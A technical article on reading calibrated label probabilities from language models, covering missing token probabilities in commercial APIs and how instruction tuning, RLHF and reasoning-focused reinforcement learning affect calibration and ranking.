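Answers still need careful wording with newer models. Ding's program does not add up the probabilities of alternative phrasings, and Ding notes that an answer's wording and length affect its score. Even so, with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, the program chose the right answer to 85% of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. This accuracy figure does not measure whether the scores are calibrated.

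Training a model on the exact format can also help. Ding trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22,791 questions from other datasets, using the prompts and answer texts that the program would later score. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 66.5% to 74.4%. Part of the gain may have come from learning to put probability on the expected wording, but the model may also have become better at answering questions.

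Listing the allowed answers in the prompt should reduce the competition, because the model can copy one of them, but the prompt can also introduce bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favored labels that were common among the prompt's worked examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were frequent in its training data. Reordering the same examples could move its accuracy on a sentiment task from near chance to near the best published results. They measured the bias by replacing the input with one that had no content, such as "N/A". If the refund prompt still gives A a probability of 0.62 when the customer's message is "N/A", the prompt itself is adding to every ticket's score, and a designer can correct for that.

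### Labels the interface leaves out

Commercial interfaces often return only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens, and programs differ in the value they assign to a label that is not among them.

Chen and colleagues looked for the rival label among the top 20 tokens and, if they found it, rescaled the two labels' probabilities. In their example for the theme of sanctity, "1" had a logprob of −0.36 and "0" had −1.20, which gave a score of 0.70 for label 1. If the rival was missing, they gave the predicted label a probability of 1.0. The final score is meant to be the probability of label 1, so their formula subtracts this value from 1 when the predicted label is 0.

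The paper's worked example gets this last step wrong. The model wrote 0 for fairness and "1" was not in the list, so the formula gives a score of 0, but the example gives 1.0. A program that followed the example would give the highest fairness score to a text the model had judged unrelated to fairness.

Even when the program applies the formula correctly, a score of 1.0 overstates what the list shows. A token missing from the list can be as probable as the last token listed, as long as its probability doesn't exceed what is left over. Suppose the top five tokens are "A" at 0.90, " A" at 0.04, "a" at 0.02, "The" at 0.015 and "**" at 0.01. "B" could then have a probability of up to 0.01, so the score for A lies between about 0.99 and 1.

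In the sample reply from Thelwall and Yang, setting the missing rating of 1 to zero was harmless because the last token on the list had a probability of about three in a billion. For ranking, though, treating missing labels as zero ties every such case at the top or bottom, which is a problem if the desk wants only the ten strongest tickets.

Basch and colleagues used a different fallback. If only one label was on the list, they used the probability of the token the model had written, without rescaling it. This avoids false certainty but can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose the probabilities for one passage are 0.80 for the positive label and 0.10 for the negative one, which gives a rescaled score of 0.89. For a second passage, the positive label is also at 0.80, but the negative one is too unlikely to make the list. The second passage scores 0.80 and ranks lower, even though its negative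 label is less likely. It would be more consistent to use the upper limit on the missing label's probability in both the score and its error range.

### Reading the same case twice

Even when the number is read off in the same way, it can change between runs. Thelwall and Yang show five replies to the same request about one article. Four had identical text, "Score: 3*". In two of these, the model gave a rating of 3 a probability of 82% and a rating of 4 a probability of 18%. In the other two, the figures were 92% and 8%. A 90% cut-off would have accepted the rating in two of these four replies.

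Hardware and software can have a similar effect. Ding ran one model on all 14,042 MMLU questions on the same graphics card with two different software systems. The number of correct answers was almost the same (11,601 and 11,595), but the chosen answer differed on 328 questions (2.3%). An error in an early version of the program had a much larger effect. It carried information from one candidate answer into the scoring of the next, which changed 9 of 20 test answers.

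Overall measures can hide changes in individual scores between runs. Chen and colleagues ran their classifier five times, and each theme's AUROC stayed the same apart from a difference of 0.01 in one run. A team that relies on individual scores would learn more by running the same few hundred cases several times and counting how many cross its cut-off from one run to another.

### Which models return token probabilities

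By late 2026, many of the leading commercial models did not make these numbers available, or did so only under some settings.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, as Dong announced. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two Gemini 3 preview models had begun to fail from one day to the next. J_Kvt asked on the same Google forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a fault or a decision. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

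Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Its page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the two settings that request token probabilities as "Ignored" and says that most unsupported settings produce no error. A pipeline moved from OpenAI to Claude through this interface would therefore receive ordinary replies without probabilities. If its code fills in 1.0 for missing values, the pipeline could keep making decisions without anyone noticing that the probabilities are missing.

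Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model. In the reference page for its chat interface, OpenAI warns that support for settings varies, "particularly for newer reasoning models". GPT-5.4 was allowed to return token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none". According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, the latter two cannot return token probabilities.

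A model may also return fewer probabilities than a pipeline needs. In tests that developers posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when asked for two or more. They did return the probability of the token they wrote. For the refund ticket, the pipeline would get 0.50 for "A" and nothing for "B", so the label probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Older models can be more dependable. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano.

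Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give designers the most control. A team that runs one on its own hardware can read the logit of every token, as Ding's program does, so no label is ever missing. Hosted services for these models may not provide that access. When Chen and colleagues requested logprobs for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, DeepSeek's own service returned −9999 for every candidate token, and they had to use GPT-4o-mini for any analysis that needed probabilities.

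## What do instruction tuning and RLHF do to the probabilities?

How closely a model's label probabilities match its accuracy depends on its training. Base models often give well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answers. Instruction-tuned models, which most automated systems use, tend to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, though the size of this effect varies a great deal between models.

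### Why base models are often calibrated

Developers train a base model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a base model answers many two-option questions and gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7, but that option is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

A probability of 0.6 would instead give a loss of 0.673. Correcting miscalibrated probabilities therefore lowers the loss, and training tends to make such corrections when they are easy to learn.

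*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Let $c$ be the model's confidence, the probability of its most likely answer, and let $f$ be how often that answer is right when the confidence is $c$. For a small $\varepsilon$, multiplying the top answer's probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ on all questions with confidence $c$, then rescaling, changes the average loss on those questions by about $\varepsilon(c - f)$. In the example, $c - f$ is 0.1, so a negative $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss. Such adjustments stop helping only when the model is calibrated, meaning that $f = c$ at every level of confidence.

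The theorem alone does not show that real models are calibrated. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused, which they consider plausible but can only partly prove. The adjustment also has to be easy to make one token at a time, so the model must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. Single-letter labels meet this condition automatically, because the next-token probabilities are the answer probabilities.

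By this argument, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but there is no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, which no longer minimizes cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were not, usually because they were overconfident.

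To test the proposed mechanism, they also trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's own answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted this well tended to be better calibrated.

The evaluations covered four sets of mathematical and factual questions. The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also measured confidence by sampling whole answers, whereas the support desk reads the probability of a letter.

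Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the probabilities that Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, assigned to the option letters in multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the model chose that option too rarely. The support desk's third option is "anything else", so its scores might have the same problem even with a base model.

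A model can become better calibrated without becoming more accurate. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models. All eight did only slightly better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, but the larger ones had a lower ECE because they assigned lower probabilities to their answers.

### How rewards change a probability

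In RLHF, developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ before this training, $p(y)$ its probability afterwards, and $r(y)$ its reward. The objective is

$$\max_p \; \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ must be the same, since the probabilities have to sum to one. So $r(y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ has the same value for every answer, and therefore

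$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For two labels, training adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$ to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Suppose A starts with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by $e^2$, or 7.39, which gives 11.1. The probability of A rises to 0.92, even though the ticket contains no new evidence for A.

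RLHF can make a model overconfident even when the reward is accurate. Suppose A is the right answer for 60% of tickets of a given type and B for the other 40%, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it samples A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward therefore gives A a probability of 1, although A is wrong on 40% of these tickets.

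Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same relationship. It rearranges the formula above to write the reward for an answer $y$ as $\beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$, up to a constant.

Training usually stops short of this optimum. Developers also train on whole responses to a wide range of prompts, few of which may look like a support ticket with three lettered options. The formula shows which way rewards push the probabilities, but the shift for a particular ticket may be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

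### When one temperature can undo the change

Dividing the new log-odds by a temperature $T$ restores the original value if

$$\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta} = (T - 1)\,\log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}$$

A single temperature can restore the original probabilities for every ticket only if the reward gaps are proportional to the original log-odds. Equal gaps are not. In the example, a temperature of 5.93 brings A back from 0.92 to 0.60. A second ticket that started at 0.80 with the same reward gap would rise to 0.97, and the same temperature would lower it to 0.64. A third that started at 0.40 would rise to 0.83, and no temperature could bring it back below 0.5.

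Equal gaps preserve the order of the tickets, and subtracting 2 from all the log-odds would restore the original scores. If the gaps differ, the order can change. A ticket that starts at 0.80 with a gap of 0.2 rises to 0.86, which puts it behind the ticket that went from 0.60 to 0.92. Reward training can therefore affect systems that use only the order of the scores, as well as those that use their values.

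One temperature may still work fairly well if the rewards track correctness. Suppose again that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the original probabilities were calibrated. A ticket that starts at a probability of $p$ then has an average reward gap of $2p - 1$, which is roughly proportional to the log-odds when $p$ is near 0.5. With $\beta$ at one third, a temperature of 2.5 has this effect:

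| Before reward training | After reward training | After dividing the log-odds by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The correction works well in the middle of the range but is too strong at the top. With a cut-off of 0.9, a system using the corrected scores would reject a ticket whose original score was 0.90.

Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its raw probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three separate sets of questions. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot repair. A calibration curve also averages over many questions, so it can look right even if the probabilities for individual questions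 have not returned to their values before RLHF.

### What the rewards favor

Reward models can pick up preferences that have little to do with correctness. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers by adding a line to existing responses that stated a confidence from 0 to 10. One comparison used two copies of the same response, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with a confidence of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad.

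This evidence is about stated confidence, and a preference for confident wording does not directly raise the probability of A relative to B. Even for stated confidence, the effect of the full training was mixed. When models answered without reasoning first, reinforcement learning lowered ECE for Llama3-8B on four of six datasets but raised it for Mistral-7B on five of six. Some of the improvement for Llama3-8B probably came from better accuracy, since a model that is always very confident has a smaller calibration error if it is right more often.

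Preference collapse is more directly relevant to label probabilities. It occurs when a model favors the preferred kind of response too strongly and neglects reasonable alternatives. This may be harmless when the task is writing an email, where one good version is enough. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that it also leads models to put too much probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions. The models they tested had ECEs of 14% to 20% after preference training, which further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced to between 2% and 7%. However, they also found that pushing the fine-tuning too far in pursuit of better performance could leave a model with calibration that this method could no longer restore.

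### Which stage of training does the harm?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided the best-known early evidence that RLHF worsened calibration, by comparing the model before and after RLHF. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of its exams barely changed, going from 73.7% to 74.0%. A team that checked only the new version's accuracy would have seen no reason to change its cut-offs.

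Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with LLaMA-7B, which they tuned on instructions and responses before applying RLHF. Instruction tuning caused most of the harm to calibration, and RLHF made little further difference. The harm generally grew as they repeated the same instruction data. It was also greater with Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, than with OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers.

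The finding that RLHF did little harm may not apply to heavier training. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA did less damage than training the whole model, so it may also have limited the effect of RLHF. They also started from a model whose calibration had already deteriorated.

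Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their argument, because supervised tuning still minimizes cross-entropy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined a similar series of Mistral models and found that the first-token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage, including the supervised one. The answers may also have become more accurate, so the added concentration does not necessarily make the probabilities worse.

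Supervised tuning can still harm calibration if the tuning data differ from the questions the model later receives, because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities only on the training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) offers this kind of mismatch as an explanation for the harm it found. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct token slightly below 1, reduced the harm with little loss of accuracy. A mismatch would also fit the results from LLaMA-7B, where a small, repetitive dataset harmed calibration the most.

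When the tuning data match the task, supervised training can repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies on the same seven tasks with different methods. The supervised version had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 for separating right answers from wrong ones. The version trained with further reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.809. The supervised version was therefore better for both ranking answers and setting cut-offs, though the experiment does not show how it would do on tasks outside the training set.

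### Six models before and after tuning

Recent models show the same problem, with large differences between families. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. Each tuned version was tested both with its chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, and with the same plain prompt as the base model.

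| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy, with template | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, no template | Tuned ECE, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
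| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the ECE of every model, by an average of 13.1 percentage points without the chat template. The template added another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training. The comparison includes only the base model and the final tuned model, so it does not separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

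A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, and an overconfident model can hardly have a higher ECE than that. Gemma 3 4B gets 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.42, so it gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1. A cut-off of 0.9 would accept nearly all of them. The ECE is 96% of the error rate for Gemma 3 27B, 82% and 89% for the two Qwen3 models, and just over half for the two Llama models. The larger models in each family have a lower ECE largely because they make fewer mistakes.

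Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they calculated ECE over the probabilities of all four options, but their figures fit an ECE calculated from the chosen answer alone. Even if Gemma 3 4B gave its chosen answer a probability of 1 and the others 0, the ECE over all four options would be only 0.21.

The Brier scores also got worse for all six models, despite the gains in accuracy. The tuned Qwen3 4B had a Brier score of 0.246 with the template, compared with the 0.197 it would have had if every answer were given a score of 0.73, its overall accuracy. The tuned Gemma models and Qwen3 30B also did worse than a constant score equal to their own accuracy, while both Llama models did better. Like the inflated score on the refund tickets, the scores that some of these models give may still rank answers usefully.

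Tuned models were still less well calibrated than their base versions when asked to check an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of "true". The tuned version had a higher ECE than the base version in all six pairs, with or without the template.

The researchers then changed who appeared to have given the answer. One version of the prompt put the proposed answer in the model's own turn of the conversation, and the other put it in the user's. The researchers inserted each of the four options themselves, so the models had not chosen these answers. Even so, the average probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 18.1 points for confidence stated as a percentage and 26.8 points for confidence stated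 in words such as "high" or "very low". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

As a precaution, a pipeline that asks a model to check an earlier answer can therefore put that answer in the user's turn. Doing so reduced the average ECE for the probability of "true" by 0.098. The scores were still inconsistent, with total confidence across the four options averaging between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. The wording may also have contributed to the differences in stated percentages, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". A lower ECE also does not show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because simply lowering an overconfident model's confidence can reduce its ECE.

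### Why some studies find little harm

Wang and Holmes (2024, *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*) argue that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of instruction tuning. They revisited an experiment in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), where tuning had raised the ECE of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three sets of questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, Wang and Holmes found that tuning worsened calibration much less, except on TruthfulQA. Answering only the questions on which the model was most certain worked about as well after tuning as before, or better. Tuning often improved the calibration of Gemma 2 27B.

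They drew ten answers to each question and had another model rate how well the answers agreed in meaning, rather than measuring a label probability. Tuning can make a model favor "The capital is Paris" over "Paris", which changes the probability of each text but not the answer. A measure based on meaning is unaffected by this change. It has no such advantage for single-letter labels, because drawing many letters at a temperature of 1 reproduces the label probabilities. The difference in measures also cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning too and still found many tuned models overconfident.

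The choice of model probably explains more. Llama 3.1 70B also had the smallest increase in ECE of the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, from 0.057 to 0.109. The two sets of results are therefore compatible for this model, and Wang and Holmes's main comparison might have looked quite different with Gemma 3 or Qwen3. The Gemma results are harder to reconcile, because Gemma 2 27B often improved while the ECE of Gemma 3 27B more than doubled. The cause is unclear because the studies used different generations of Gemma, different questions and different measures.

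Question wording may explain some of the remaining variation. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. Two research teams could therefore get different results from the same tuned model just by wording their questions differently.

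Some early commercial models also had fairly accurate scores. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with similar scores. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not show how tuning affected either one. But it does show that a team can't assume a score will mean the same thing after replacing one model with another, since a cut-off of 0.95 would have let through many more errors with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

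Developers rarely publish the figures a team would need to anticipate such a change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

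## What does the number mean when the model reasons first?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because their developers trained them to. The probability of a label then depends on that reasoning as well as the question. If the chain ends with "so the company charged her twice and owes a refund", the next token is almost certain to be A. A probability of 0.99 is then a good forecast of the next token but weak evidence that the reasoning was right.

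*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the answer given only the question from uncertainty given the question and one particular chain. An average connects the two. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ a chain of reasoning, the probability that the model ends up answering A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the support desk runs the model ten times on the double-charge ticket. Seven reasoning chains end in A and three in B, and each time the chosen label has a probability of 0.99. A single run therefore gives 0.99 for either A or B, but the average probability of A over the ten runs is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.70.

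With a cut-off of 0.9 for A, the ticket would pass on seven of the ten runs but fail if the system used the average. A bettor following the Kelly rule would stake 98% of their capital on a single reading of 0.99, but 39% on the average. Because each chain of reasoning almost determines the label, counting the answers gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities. Counting also works with reasoning models whose interfaces do not return token probabilities.

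The 0.70 is an estimate of how often the model answers A. Measuring how often that answer is right requires comparing the model's answers with closed tickets.

### How reasoning affects the ranking

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They scored each answer by its token probability and by agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. They measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of questions. The last column covers a version trained to reason.

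| | No reasoning | Reasoning when prompted | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMMU-Pro (exam questions)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Ranking by agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| **MathVista (mathematics)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
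| Ranking by agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

The MMMU-Pro answers were single tokens, so they are the closest match to the support desk's labels. Reasoning made the answers more accurate on both sets, but it made their probabilities less useful, even for ordinal decisions. Agreement usually improved, but on a task of naming pet breeds, its ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the model reasoned. Agreement can also remain badly calibrated. With prompted reasoning, its ECE on MMMU-Pro was 0.336.

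To test whether the chain itself was inflating the probabilities, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the chosen answer in the chain and recalculated the answer's probability. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The test was less clear on mathematics, where masking random tokens substantially harmed the ranking, perhaps because it removed steps the solution needed.

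*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that text-only models also assigned higher probabilities to their answers after reasoning, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers.

One workaround is to read the label probability before the chain is complete. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model. It cuts the chain off at 95% of its length, asks for a one-token answer and corrects the resulting probabilities with a fitted temperature. This needs only one chain, but the answer will already be settled if the chain reaches its conclusion before the cutoff.

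### What repeated sampling costs

Each extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason generated an average of 1,879 tokens before its one-token answer, so ten samples would take almost 19,000 tokens. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If seven of them are A, a standard 95% interval for how often the model answers A runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the desk could not tell whether the true rate is above a cut-off of 0.8.

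Unanimous samples are even less informative. If a model answers A 93% of the time, almost half of all sets of ten samples will be all As, since $0.93^{10}$ is about 0.48. Tickets with unanimous answers all tie, so agreement cannot rank them. Samples will also be unanimous if the model makes the same mistake in every chain.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that some systems save computation by stopping sampling once the answers agree. This works well for choosing an answer but leaves less evidence for estimating a probability. A model that gives a particular answer only half the time would still give it three times in a row on one attempt in eight.

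Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extra samples help. Across three open reasoning models, the AUROC of agreement on mathematics was 0.706 with two samples, 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1. Averaging two-sample agreement with the confidence that the models stated in words raised the AUROC to 0.842, higher than agreement alone achieved with eight samples.

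A model can also learn to list several answers in one chain of reasoning. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a confidence. This took 510 tokens on average, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence. However, the three-diagnosis model's top diagnosis was correct less often (43% against 55%).

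### Why training on checkable answers raises confidence

Developers train many reasoning models with RLVR, often using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of how confident the model was. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

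Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. On problems from a 2024 competition, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, the changes were:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
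| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The overconfidence error includes only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy. The formula in the paper divides by the total number of cases, which cannot give a result above the ECE, so Ma and colleagues probably divided by the number of cases in those bins. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident, even though the average gap over all answers shrank as accuracy improved.

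Ma and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the whole response, not of the label alone. That probability is the product of all the token probabilities. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, would score only 0.37, so their means of 0.88 and 0.98 suggest that they adjusted for length. With or without that adjustment, the score can rise just because the wording has become more predictable.

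*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) evaluates a score closer to a label probability, the average probability of the answer tokens alone, in Qwen3-8B after RLVR training. On mathematics, the score had an ECE of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.76. On other subjects, it had an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The comparison does not include the same score before training, so it does not show how much of the problem RLVR caused.

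Ma and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to mode collapse. RLVR allows this collapse but does not require it, because it maximizes the total probability of the correct responses to a question. Two correct responses with a probability of 0.5 each earn the same reward as one with a probability of 1. Ma and colleagues state in a proposition that every optimal model gives a single correct response a probability of 1 unless training also encourages variety, but their own appendix shows that this is too strong.

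For label probabilities, this distinction makes little difference, because all the correct responses end in the same label. A label probability near 1 is appropriate on a question whose answer the model has learned. A problem arises with questions that the model cannot reliably tell apart, because always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward, as in the RLHF example. Ma and colleagues add that the high probabilities can carry over to similar but unfamiliar questions, where the answer may be wrong.

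They also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. If right responses tend to be more confident than wrong ones, making right responses more likely also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient. Suppose a model gives a right response with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong one with confidence 0.7 the other half. Its average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.50. If training raises the share of right responses to 0.6, average confidence rises to 0.82 and accuracy to 0.60, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't always conflict, so calibration training may not have to make a model less accurate.

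### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. Puri and colleagues give the reward as

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. With $p = 0.7$, stating 0.99 earns 0.41 on average and stating 0.7 earns 0.49. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

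Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The confidence target is halfway between the response's own result and the accuracy of its group. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.128 with DCPO, compared with 0.372 with plain GRPO.

A weakness of the DCPO reward is that it penalizes the absolute difference from the target rather than its square. If the model cannot distinguish the right responses from the wrong ones among the eight, its reward is highest when it assigns 0.875 to all of them, although only 75% are right. A squared penalty would make 0.75 the best choice.

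Three newer methods change how the model learns or reports its confidence:

- **CalibSFT**, from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, adds supervised training before reinforcement learning. Three models they tested stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and reinforcement learning can adjust only the values that a model actually produces. CalibSFT first trains the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence range. Starting RLCR from this point reduced its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.
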